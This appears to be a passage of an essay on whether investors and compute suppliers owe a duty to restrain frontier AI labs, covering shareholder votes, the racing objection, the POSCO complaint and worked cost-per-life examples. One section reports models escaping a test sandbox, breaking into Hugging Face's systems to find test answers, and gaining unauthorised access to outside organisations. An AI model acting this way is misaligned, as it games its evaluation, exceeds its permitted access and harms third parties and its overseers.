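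These results apply only partly to AI labs. A cloud company that supplies a lab has more leverage than a fund with a small stake, so it might do better than 18%. But holding back a flagship model would probably cost a lab far more than most of the changes in these studies cost the companies. A request for test results is more likely to succeed. A backer that needs a year to persuade a lab would also have to start at least a year before the release.

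A lab's concern for its reputation could help a backer restrain it. Karakaş and colleagues found that companies with a reputation to protect were more likely to comply, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful lab. It may now have less of that reputation to protect, since *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as losing allies in the safety movement. Kölbel and colleagues also report that companies with good ratings were more likely to give way, so if labs behave similarly, backers will find it easiest to restrain those that least need it.

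### Voting compared with selling

An investor who dislikes what a company does can vote for change or sell. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare these options in a mathematical model. Each company is either dirty, which causes harm *h*, or clean, which costs a fixed amount *d*. Shareholders give other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 0 is pure selfishness. A shareholder votes for the clean option if:

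λ × (h − d) > the shareholder's own loss

Suppose cleaning up costs a company $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $10,000. If they give other people's welfare a weight of 0.01, the $20 billion net benefit to society counts for $200 million in their decision, so they vote to clean up. Voting therefore produces the best result for society as long as most shareholders care even slightly about other people, while selling shares does so only if everyone cares a good deal. If most shareholders are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling works better, though usually not well enough.

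The model assumes that shareholders have small stakes and that their votes bind the company. A founder with the same weight of 0.01 who owned half the company in the example would lose $5 billion by cleaning up, and so would vote against it. At Anthropic, the founders' special share outvotes everyone else on general matters. The model also assumes that everybody knows how large the harm is, but researchers disagree enormously about AI risk.

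The model is too pessimistic when applied to AI because it assumes that harm is spread so thinly that no individual suffers much. Selfish shareholders in the model therefore never vote to prevent it. But an AI catastrophe could kill the shareholders, so even selfish ones would have a reason to vote for restraint if they believed the danger was real.

### How shareholders have voted on AI

Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon back frontier labs, and their own shareholders have voted on several proposals about AI. The figures below come from Microsoft's official results, PRI (an international network of investors), *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), and Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

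| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on how well it checks for human rights abuses by customers | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on its oversight of data used in AI | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on the risk of censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | An outside review of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% |
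| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on its oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI in the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% |
| Amazon, 2026 | An advisory council on AI for workers | 0.001% |

All of the proposals failed. According to Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders how to vote, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The decline may partly reflect a change in what shareholders were asked to vote on, because support for the data proposal at Alphabet hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

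Alphabet's results also understate support among its outside investors. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that the proposal on data would have won 37.6% of the vote without the shares that carry ten votes each, nearly all of which belong to insiders. The estimate assumes that the holders of those shares all voted with the board.

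A shareholder proposal can influence a company without passing, though this is hard to prove. SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group, complained that Alphabet's board had removed clear responsibility for overseeing AI, and asked it to write that responsibility into the audit committee's charter. Alphabet replied that it had already created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. Investor pressure may have contributed to that decision, but Alphabet might have created the committee anyway.

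None of the proposals in the table asked a company to delay a model or to restrain a lab it had invested in, so nobody knows how shareholders would respond to such a request. Shareholders may soon have fewer chances to make one, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed scrapping Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that governs shareholder proposals (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). However, Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' rights to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

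### Whether other investors would step in

An investor that sells its shares takes no money out of the lab, because the buyer takes its place. If enough investors sell, the share price may fall, and managers who are paid in shares may change course to win those investors back. But Broccardo and colleagues point out that selfish investors will buy the cheaper shares, which offsets part of the fall.

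In their review, Kölbel and colleagues describe a model in which at least 20% of investors must shun a company before a reform costing 5% of its annual cash flow becomes worthwhile. In another model, the figure is 8% for the investments needed to limit climate change. They warn that both figures depend heavily on simplified assumptions, and they found no direct evidence that avoiding a company's shares had changed its practices.

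Refusing to provide new money is more promising. Young, small companies often can't grow without outside funding, and Chambers and colleagues note that cuts in venture capital, private equity or new bonds can affect a company's finances. A refusal would therefore have mattered most when a lab was new and had few other offers. An early backer known for caring about safety also gave the lab credibility, which may have been harder to replace than the money. Anthropic now has over $100 billion in cash, so losing one investor would matter much less.

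Computing power is harder to replace than money because another supplier must have suitable chips and data centres available. If one does, the supplier that leaves loses its influence for good, so it should be slow to carry out a threat to leave.

### Whether restraint would help a more careless rival

The racing objection is that slowing one lab hands its customers and its lead to another. This is particularly worrying if the restrained lab is the more careful one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies on safety. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66) and xAI received an F (0.65), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Amazon and Google have leverage over Anthropic but no comparable stake in xAI. If they slowed Anthropic and its business went to xAI, the world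 could become more dangerous.

The grades are only rough evidence of that. The index relies on public data and on what companies tell the graders, so a secretive lab may score worse than it deserves. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mistral, the French lab that came last, said the method penalises open-source work like its own. The grades also don't measure how much harm each lab could do. A fairly careful lab with the most capable model might pose a greater risk than a careless lab whose models are far behind.

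A lab can also rank first without being safe. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company received an A in any category. Rankings can change quickly too, and the index records xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. An investor that chose not to restrain a lab because it was the most careful this year would have to keep checking that it still was.

Some critics reject the idea that Anthropic is the careful lab. Shortly before Anthropic's IPO in November 2026, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also say it has weakened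 its safety pledges, lobbied for self-serving regulation, and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also reports support from winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, who co-wrote the model of voting and selling. People with such different views on AI would probably disagree about what investors should do, but the range of names makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint.

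The accusation about pledges has some support. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and said it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The usual defence is that a lab which stops alone will fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how that reasoning leads to a cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every lab a reason to weaken its commitments further. On this view, a backer that protects the careful lab's lead helps drive the race that makes the lab less careful.

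Which side is right depends on what the other labs would do if Anthropic slowed down. If they are racing largely because Anthropic is, restraining it could slow everyone, but if they would race regardless, it would mainly change who wins. Neither the statement nor the safety index shows which is true. But labs have weakened their pledges before, so a lab's good intentions are a poor reason for its backers not to intervene.

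The racing objection is strongest against a long pause by a single lab. It is much weaker against a safeguard that takes a week, such as an extra round of testing, and it is also weaker when a backer can apply the same condition to several labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Microsoft required the same outside evaluation from both before it hosted a new model, neither would lose ground to the other. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese labs could still gain, so the condition would have to be light enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to bear.

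### Whether the restraint would make AI safer

A lab can hold something back without reducing the danger. For example, delaying a public release keeps a model away from terrorists, but the lab may keep using it to build the next model. Outside researchers would also know less about how the unreleased model behaves.

| Restraint | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Keeps a dangerous ability from the public | The lab keeps using the model internally |
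| Delay a training run | Gives researchers time to study existing models | The lab does no extra safety work in that time |
| Reduce computing power | Slows the lab's work in general | Managers cut safety research first |
| Require an outside evaluation | Can reveal a danger in time to fix it | The evaluators lack access or good tests |
| Require tighter security | Makes the model harder to steal | The model itself behaves dangerously |

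The right restraint depends on the threat. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, delaying its release or removing that ability would directly reduce the risk. If the danger comes from AI systems taking over the lab's research, a rule about releases would not address it, and the investor would need a condition on how the lab uses its models internally.

Cutting computing power is the crudest option and the one that suppliers most clearly control. It could slow a dangerous training run, but the lab's managers would still decide what work to drop. A supplier that wants more safety work would do better to reserve some capacity for that work, or to make extra capacity depend on specific tests. It should also state what the lab must do to keep its computing power, because a lab that expects to lose it regardless has no reason to improve.

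Outside evaluation is probably the best general condition for investors to set, since it produces information before anyone has to decide on a step as costly as a pause. But a lab could pass a poor test and then use the result as a defence, so a backer should ask what the evaluators could see and which dangers their tests could have missed.

### What backers want and what they know

A backer might also use its leverage to speed up a lab. Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia chips when Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in it. The two investors could therefore expect orders worth at least twice their investment. They would lose some of those sales if Anthropic permanently needed less computing power.

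Backers also have to answer to their own investors. Okemwa (2026), in *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*, describes a lawsuit accusing Microsoft of misleading investors with overly optimistic claims about its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI. The complaint is about growth rather than safety, so an executive facing that kind of lawsuit has little incentive to tell shareholders that the company deliberately slowed one of its biggest customers.

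Labs may respond more to this commercial pressure than to their own safeguards. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a post by a critic who claims that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal governance does. This is one critic's opinion, but if it is true, backers affect safety whenever they set a revenue target, even if they never mention safety.

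Google both profits from Anthropic's growth and competes with it, so Anthropic could reasonably suspect that a request to wait three months was meant to give Google time to catch up. The request might still be right, because the model could be dangerous whatever Google's motive. But a selfish motive may lead a backer to choose the restraint that hurts a competitor most instead of the one that reduces risk most. Google could reduce the suspicion by letting an independent evaluator decide when Anthropic had met the condition and by accepting the same condition for its own models.

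Good motives don't help an investor that doesn't understand the danger. Google and Microsoft employ many AI researchers, while an investment group such as SoftBank would probably have to hire outside experts. Technical skill isn't always enough. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) recounts how Microsoft at first failed to find that the Israeli military was misusing its technology. A second review, which Microsoft began only after press reports, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud.

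The account shows that a supplier can host something harmful without noticing, though it comes from campaigners seeking votes for a shareholder proposal, and Microsoft knows far more about OpenAI than about an ordinary cloud customer. The campaigners are asking Microsoft to report on how well it detects such misuse, and shareholders were due to vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026. A backer that can't tell what its customers are doing with its computers is poorly placed to decide which of their models to stop.

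### When the chance of success is small or unknown

A backer may honestly conclude that its chance of reducing the risk is tiny. If being able to prevent harm is enough to create a duty, even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe can oblige the backer to make a phone call, though not necessarily to give up $30 billion.

It is harder to know what to do when restraint could either help or backfire. Suppose a backer with a capacity of 0.15 thinks a pause is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points or to raise it by the same amount. Pressing for a pause would then do no good on average. But if the backer could first find out which was true, it would press only in the good case:

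0.5 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.0075 percentage points

That is worth 600,000 lives on average. A real investigation would be less conclusive and so worth less, but the backer can still have a strong duty to investigate before it has any duty to restrain the lab.

The view that ability alone creates no duty gives a different reason to investigate. On this view, a supplier acts wrongly if it knowingly or recklessly helps a lab impose an unacceptable risk, even if the lab would have found another supplier. It therefore has to find out what its chips are for and how the lab manages the danger. If what it learns is bad enough, it should stop contributing, even if leaving would change nothing. Someone who holds this view but also cares about consequences could let the supplier stay while it had a realistic chance of improving the lab's safeguards, but not indefinitely.

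Wood's view requires reasonable efforts, not success. An investor that doesn't know whether it has leverage can't yet tell what efforts would be reasonable, so finding out is part of the effort. Under both the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidance, companies should look for risks in their business relationships.

An individual investor's small chance of success would matter least to Young, because her model relies on collective action. She would treat the racing objection as a reason to ask governments and the other labs' backers what it would take to slow every lab.

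So under all four positions, a strategic backer can have a duty to investigate. The view based on ability applies this duty most widely, since it would also cover a billionaire with no stake who had good reason to think they could help. For a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, a reasonable investigation would include having its lawyers check when it may suspend service, asking the lab for its test results, and paying independent experts to judge whether a particular safeguard would work. The company should also consider how rivals would respond.

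The duty to investigate has limits, because more research is worthwhile only while it could change the backer's decision. A backer that keeps commissioning reports until after a model's release has in effect decided not to act. Some steps, such as asking a lab to fix a known security flaw, take so little effort and are so unlikely to backfire that a backer needn't wait for the investigation to finish.

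## Whether passive funders owe less, or nothing

Amazon can pay experts to judge whether a safeguard at Anthropic would work. A teacher with ten Anthropic shares can vote and write a letter, but neither is likely to change anything. The teacher might owe a smaller version of what Amazon owes, a different kind of duty, or nothing.

### Threshold, degree and kind

On a *threshold view*, an investor below some level of power has no duty to restrain the lab. This fits the principle that "ought implies can" and allows for people's limited attention. But any threshold looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a holder of 1% should have a duty and a holder of 0.9% none. The view also implies that if 10,000 people each owned 0.01% of a lab and the threshold was 1%, none of them would have a duty, although together they could replace the board.

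A low chance of success doesn't justify a threshold either when the stakes are this high. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance that eight billion people die by 1 in 3,000, saving about 2.7 million lives on average. A shareholder whose letter had a one-in-a-billion chance of securing it would save about 0.0027 lives on average. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 could do as much good with $13, which is roughly the value of the time the letter takes. So a tiny chance limits how much time and money a shareholder should spend on the attempt, but they may still have a duty to fill in the ballot even if they have none to fly to the annual meeting.

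On a *degree view*, an investor's duties shrink as its power falls but never disappear. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but its defenders need to explain what shrinks, because nobody can cast a twentieth of a vote. The best candidate is how much an investor must be willing to sacrifice. An investor with a twentieth of another's power might have to sacrifice up to a twentieth as much.

Others see a difference in kind, where a strategic backer must intervene and a passive funder must vote, ask questions or join other investors. This gives small investors clearer instructions, but it can also encourage a fund to vote without considering what else it could do. The different tasks may also all come from one duty to make reasonable efforts, which for an investor without a veto usually means voting and asking questions. The duties differ more when an investor's power comes with a role. A backer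 with a board observer, for example, has to pay attention to what that person learns from confidential safety reports.

In one respect, passive funders may owe more than strategic backers, because they have a stronger reason not to invest in the first place. Langtry thought it wrong to buy shares in a persistently misbehaving company unless the buyer can and will stop the misbehaviour. A strategic backer can defend its stake by pointing to its influence, but a passive funder usually can't.

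### The POSCO complaint

In the best-known dispute about small shareholders, four campaign groups complained in October 2012 that POSCO, a South Korean steel company, was ignoring human rights in its plans for a steel plant and port in the Indian state of Odisha. They alleged that the project would displace more than 20,000 people. Their complaint also named two minority shareholders, the Dutch pension fund ABP (with its manager, APG) and Norway's oil fund, which Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) runs for the state. The Norwegian fund owned 0.9% of POSCO, a stake worth about $240 million.

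The groups complained to *national contact points*, offices that governments set up to promote the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and hear complaints under them. The Guidelines are voluntary for companies, and their human rights chapter follows the UN Guiding Principles.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) asked the Norwegian office to reject the complaint. In *Complaint regarding POSCO*, it argues that the Guidelines apply to the companies it invests in but not to NBIM as a minority shareholder. In its view, a small stake is not a business relationship and does not link NBIM directly to any harm the company causes.

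The UN human rights office took the opposite view in an April 2013 letter to SOMO, a Dutch research group involved in the complaint. According to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2013), the UN office found nothing in the Guiding Principles that limits them to majority shareholders. The office advised that an institutional investor with a minority stake should take the same steps as any other company directly linked to a harm, using or increasing its leverage and considering selling its stake if that fails.

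A month later the Norwegian office found that NBIM had breached the Guidelines by refusing to cooperate and by having no strategy for human rights risks other than child labour. NBIM had answered none of the office's 32 written questions, but it disputes the first finding and says it answered questions at a meeting in February. Under the office's findings, a small shareholder that hears a serious allegation should look into it and, if it is credible, press the company, alone or with others. The office did not investigate whether POSCO had harmed anyone. It did not expect NBIM to compensate the villagers, because NBIM was linked to the alleged abuses but had not contributed to them.

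The Norwegian National Contact Point also rejected the idea that 0.9% of the shares brings only 0.9% of the influence. It wrote that leverage "is not a mathematical calculation" and gave reasons specific to the fund, including its size, its link to the state, and its public process for excluding companies, which other investors copy. The fund had already pressed Monsanto over child labour in India when it held a smaller percentage of that company than of POSCO. Few passive funders have such advantages, so the case applies better to a well-known fund with a small stake than to a teacher with ten shares.

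The Dutch investors, by contrast, accepted mediation, contacted POSCO and began drafting terms for an independent investigation with the groups that had complained about them. According to OECD Watch, that part of the case ended in an agreement, and the Dutch contact point then also confirmed that the Guidelines cover minority shareholdings.

NBIM's best argument is that someone who buys existing shares usually gives the company no money. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) replies in *How the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Relate to Investors* (2013) that no link between organisations is more direct than ownership. That is an exaggeration, because a supplier whose chips train a model is more closely involved in it than someone who bought 0.9% of the lab on the stock exchange. But shareholders can vote and question management in ways that outsiders can't, and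 NBIM itself regards voting as its main tool for influencing company boards. An investor that uses its relationship with a company for influence can't easily deny that the relationship exists. IHRB argues more usefully that being a minority shareholder affects how an investor meets its responsibility, but not whether it has one.

Other advice has mostly supported that distinction. Ruggie has said that his Principles clearly apply to institutional investors, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors*. OHCHR (2021), the UN human rights office, advised that holding shares is a business relationship, and that active or passive management affects only the degree of leverage. Linklaters' *Nominee shareholders responsible for human rights impacts of investees says UN* reports that the Swiss contact point accepted a complaint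 about a bank's index funds, the first time any contact point had recognised that nominee shareholders have this responsibility. None of this advice is legally binding, and a complaint against an investor it covers may not lead to a finding against that investor. In 2015 the Norwegian office decided not to proceed with a later complaint about the fund's shares in POSCO and Daewoo, another Korean company, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norwegian OECD Natl. Contact Point decides not to proceed with case* (2015).

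These standards set no minimum stake. They let investors with thousands of holdings set priorities, provided they start where harm is most severe and most likely. A fund that ranked its holdings this way would probably put a frontier lab near the top, even if its stake were small.

### Investors who track an index

An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the 500 largest American companies, and holds them regardless of the companies' conduct. People call this passive investing, but the largest index managers own several percent of most big listed companies, which gives them much more influence than a typical passive funder. They also hold indirect stakes in the labs. If Google holds 13.7% of Anthropic's stock, as Anthropic's filing projected, a fund with 1% of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has an indirect interest in about 0.14% of Anthropic.

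Index managers sometimes argue that they can't sell the biggest technology companies because those companies are too large a part of the market. They cite OECD guidance for institutional investors, which accepts that some categories of company may be necessary to diversify a portfolio. In *Index investors can't shirk responsibility on big tech, AI and human rights*, Pachoud and Grova, two former UN advisers on business and human rights, call this reading of the guidance plausible but dangerous. They argue that an investor that can't easily sell has a greater obligation to use its leverage by stating what it expects of the company, coordinating with other investors, supporting shareholder resolutions and, if necessary, voting against management. If all of that fails, they argue, whoever set the fund's mandate should reconsider it, since the fund could track a different index.

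An investor that can't sell does have a stronger duty to try everything else, but it also has less leverage and so less chance of success, because the company knows it won't sell. The point about mandates is stronger because it identifies who can act. A manager who has promised to track an index can't drop Alphabet, but the pension trustees who hired the manager can ask for a different index or insist on a say in how the manager votes.

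Norway is now arguing about this. Pachoud and Grova report that the finance minister worried that the Council on Ethics would scrutinise the oil fund's big technology holdings, and that selling them would compromise the fund's index-tracking model. The government paused the council's work on exclusions. In November 2025 it appointed a committee to review the fund's ethical rules, according to Regjeringen.no's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026).

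The committee reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed that when the council finds a risk of serious ethical breaches, Norges Bank should normally try to influence the company first, and could still exclude it if that failed (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). The bank would choose the measure, and the council would no longer recommend one. Schjerva warns in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (2026) that Google, Microsoft and other technology giants could in practice be largely safe from exclusion. The plan still has to go through a public consultation before the government decides (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

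It makes sense for an investor to try influence first if selling its shares would take no money out of a lab. But influence works less well if the company knows the investor will never exclude it. In 2013 the Norwegian National Contact Point thought the fund's public exclusion process was one reason companies took it seriously, so a fund that protected Google from exclusion would give up some of its leverage over the company.

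### Fund clients who can't see the lab

Many people fund AI labs through someone else. A pension scheme might invest in a private fund, whose manager buys shares in a lab. In a 2026 column in Institutional Investor, Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, argues that such clients see almost nothing of a lab's safety practice and know only what the manager chooses to tell them. He says hardly any of them ask whether the manager looked at safety before investing. They also have no vote, unlike shareholders in listed companies.

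Calvello's main evidence is an incident in July 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. Two of the three hadn't known until Anthropic told them. Calvello reasons that if the labs' own testers noticed only afterwards, an outside investor is very unlikely to spot such a failure.

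This could support a threshold view, since people who can't see a danger can't be expected to prevent it. Calvello draws the opposite conclusion. Pension trustees already ask about other risks they can't observe, such as a borrower's chance of default, and he thinks they should ask fund managers about AI in the same way:

- What are the safety controls, and who outside the company can verify them?
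- How quickly would the fund learn that a control had failed?
- Who would be accountable if the system harmed a third party?
- Does anyone at the company have the authority to halt deployment, and have they ever used it?

Calvello thinks trustees who don't ask may be breaching their *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty to look after other people's money with care. No court ruling supports this yet, and the duty is to the scheme's members rather than the public. A trustee worried only about members' savings might reasonably oppose a safeguard that protected strangers at the scheme's expense. But members would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, so a safeguard against one would usually serve both them and the public.

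His argument does weaken the excuse of ignorance. Ignorance is a fair excuse for a client who asked and got an evasive answer, but a poor one for a client who never asked. A small pension scheme that asks alone may get a standard reply, but if half of a manager's clients ask, the manager will have to put the questions to the lab.

### Foundations that bought a small stake

Three American foundations bought shares in Anthropic in 2024, partly in the hope of influencing it. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that the Ford Foundation paid $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. They bought from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was selling nearly 30 million shares for $884 million.

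ImpactAlpha puts the three foundations' total at just under 250,000 shares, but Omidyar Network (2024) puts it at just under 50,000. At FTX's average price of about $30 a share, $7.5 million buys roughly 250,000 shares and $1.5 million roughly 50,000, so Omidyar's figure is probably for its own purchase.

The foundations got no side agreements. Omidyar's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, told ImpactAlpha that they were "under no illusions" about their influence. In ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negrón confirm that the stake brought no specific voting or governance rights, but wonder whether the foundations could "punch above their weight". Susan Mac Cormac, a lawyer they interviewed, thought the key was for investors with a social purpose to secure a voice at board level, which these foundations didn't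 have.

On the contribution view, the foundations owe very little, because their money went to FTX's creditors and none of it to Anthropic. But they may have contributed their good name, which all three accepted could help Anthropic look more responsible than it was. All three also said that they would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values. That commitment gives them a duty that an ordinary buyer of the same shares lacks. Omidyar Network also said publicly that it hoped investors like itself would help to protect Anthropic's safety priorities. It bought shares for that reason, so it can hardly deny now that it has some responsibility for safety.

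These accounts date from the time of the purchase, so they record hopes rather than results. Kubzansky's main request was that workers have a say when companies bring in AI. A small investor can easily use up its influence on one issue, and that issue may not be catastrophic risk.

### Two investors and one safeguard

In a hypothetical case, investors A and B each buy $5 billion of newly issued shares in a lab on the same day. The lab's next release carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. A safeguard would cut that risk by a third, a reduction of 1 in 3,000. The lab won't adopt it unless an investor presses for it.

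A supplies the lab's computing power. Pressure from A has a 20% chance of securing the safeguard but would cost A $500 million in lost business. B only holds shares. Pressure from B has a 1% chance of securing the safeguard and would cost B $1 million, mostly for staff and advisers.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 0.20 × 1/3,000 = 1 in 15,000 | 0.01 × 1/3,000 = 1 in 300,000 |
| Lives saved on average | 533,000 | 26,700 |
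| Cost per life saved | About $940 | About $38 |

A's effort removes 20 times as much risk as B's but costs 500 times as much, so B's removes 25 times as much risk per dollar.

B's better value for money doesn't excuse A, because B can't spend $500 million on writing letters and get 500 times the result. Most of the available reduction still depends on A. But B's low cost does affect who should go first. If B does, there is a 1% chance that A never has to spend its $500 million, which is worth $5 million to A on average. A would therefore benefit from paying B's costs and asking it to start at once.

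Under Singer's principle, both investors must act, because pressing the lab would save more lives than giving the same money to charity. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save 100,000 people with A's $500 million, while A can expect to save 533,000 by pressing the lab. B's $1 million would save 200 people through the charity and 26,700 through pressure. Scanlon's milder principle might excuse A but not B, even though A has 20 times the power. B's $1 million is a tiny cost for an investor with $5 billion in one lab. A's $500 million is a tenth of its investment, which would be a moderate cost for a technology giant and perhaps a crippling one for a smaller company. Miller's complaint that the capacity principle mixes up effectiveness and cost applies here too, because A is the more effective investor but would also lose far more by acting.

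On the contribution view, A and B have equally good reasons to act because they invested the same amount. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and few contribution theorists would accept that risk without the safeguard. Both investors should therefore refuse the lab any more money until it adopts the safeguard, however much power they have. A should also press the lab, because A has the better means. But it seems unfair for A to bear nearly all the cost when B contributed just as much to the danger. A could make the attempt because it has more power, while the two share the cost according to their contributions. If they split the $501 million equally, each would pay $250.5 million, and B would owe A $249.5 million. A's profits from selling the lab computing power and the danger that its chips add would both be reasons to reduce B's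 share.

Young would hold both investors responsible as participants, and would normally expect more of A because of its power. She gave no formula for weighing power against cost, so the figures of 20 and 25 wouldn't settle the matter for her. She would still hold both investors responsible after one failed attempt.

A and B also both have the connection that Wood requires. A's duty is stronger because it has more leverage, but weaker because its cost is greater, while the threat is the same for both. B's 1% chance might not count as an appreciable difference by itself, but Wood also counts what a company can achieve with others, so B would at least have to look for allies.

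A threshold view would excuse B if the threshold were, say, a 5% chance of success. That is hard to defend when B can save an average of 26,700 people for $38 each. The degree view handles the case better. If A must bear up to $500 million, then B, with a twentieth of the capacity, must bear up to $25 million, which is far more than its actual cost.

### Equal power, unequal money

Now suppose a third investor, C, put $50 million into the lab when it was new and has kept a board seat since. A invested $5 billion much later. This time A and C each have a 20% chance of securing the safeguard, and pressing for it would cost either of them $10 million. The chance would still be 20% if both pressed for it.

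If ability matters, A and C differ only in what they would lose. The cost is 20% of C's investment and 0.2% of A's, so A should go first. On the contribution view, A should also go first, because it invested 100 times as much. But money is a rough measure of contribution, since the lab might have closed without C's $50 million, in which case C made A's investment possible.

The two views have different implications if A refuses. On the ability view, C then has the whole duty, because it can still save 533,000 people on average for $10 million. A contribution theorist could object that C helped create only a small part of the danger and needn't make up for A's refusal. C might fairly ask A for the money later, but having made only a hundredth of the investment is a poor reason to let the release go ahead without the safeguard.

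### Thirty investors like B

B may also have company. Suppose that 30 investors each have B's 1% chance. If all of them press the lab separately, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

That is higher than A's 20%, for $30 million instead of $500 million. A joint demand from all 30 might be even more likely to work, because the lab would worry about its next funding round. If it had a 40% chance of working, it would lower the risk by 1 in 7,500, twice as much as A could.

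This changes B's own capacity. Capacity depends on an investor's best available effort, and B's best effort may be to call the other 29. Suppose B spends $5 million on organising and has a 25% chance of bringing the group together, which would not otherwise form. B's capacity is then:

0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10

That is ten times what B could achieve alone, and half of A's capacity at a hundredth of A's cost. An investor that calls itself powerless has often counted only what it can do alone. Young's parameter of collective ability also covers what it could do with others.

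There is some evidence that groups of investors can change how companies behave. The Norwegian National Contact Point cites a coalition of 11 investors that pressed ten mining and energy companies over indigenous people's rights and judged that five had improved. Another group of 16 investors reported that 16 electronics companies' scores for handling the risk of buying minerals from a conflict zone rose by 23% on average. The investors scored the companies themselves and had no comparison group, so some may have improved anyway.

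Forming the group is the hard part. When Kubzansky heard about the Anthropic shares, he called Ford's president and then nearly a dozen other foundation heads. Only Ford and Nathan Cummings joined him. Others couldn't get approval before the auction closed, and a couple withdrew because they doubted their money would make a difference to a company that already had so much. Signing a joint letter should be easier than buying shares on a tight deadline, but a 25% chance of recruiting 29 investors may still be optimistic.

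Each member can also find a reason to stay out. If the lab will give in once 20 investors sign and 25 already have, one more signature changes nothing, and any one of the 25 could withdraw without affecting the result. But if six of them withdraw for that reason, the demand fails. Investors rarely know in advance how many others will sign, so each has some chance of being decisive, and that chance justifies spending $1 million or less. An investor that lets the others pay is also relying on an effort that would fail if they all did the same.

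### Whether power adds a duty when contribution is equal

A and B invested the same amount on the same terms. Suppose each spends $1 million on a carefully argued letter and the lab ignores both letters. B has done nearly all it could alone, though it should still look for allies. A passed up a 20% chance of securing the safeguard. If A could have afforded the attempt, it failed in a duty that B met, and only A's power explains the difference.

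When two investors have contributed equally, the one with the power to restrain the lab therefore has an additional duty to try, since only that investor can. Power here increases that investor's existing responsibility, because both investors were already responsible for helping to pay for the release.

A contributes chips as well as money, which complicates the comparison. Suppose instead that A supplies no chips, and that its 20% chance of success comes from a personal friendship between its chief executive and the lab's. If A presses the lab, it might lose that friendship and some favourable terms in the next funding round. A should still press the lab, and its duty is if anything clearer than before, because it now risks less for the same chance of success.

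B's lack of power excuses it from making that call, but not from voting, asking what the safeguard would cost, approaching other investors or refusing to fund the next round. Someone with ten shares owes far less, perhaps a few minutes with the ballot each year. A worker whose pension scheme tracks an index, and who has no say over the scheme or its votes, may owe nothing unless the trustees ask members what they want.
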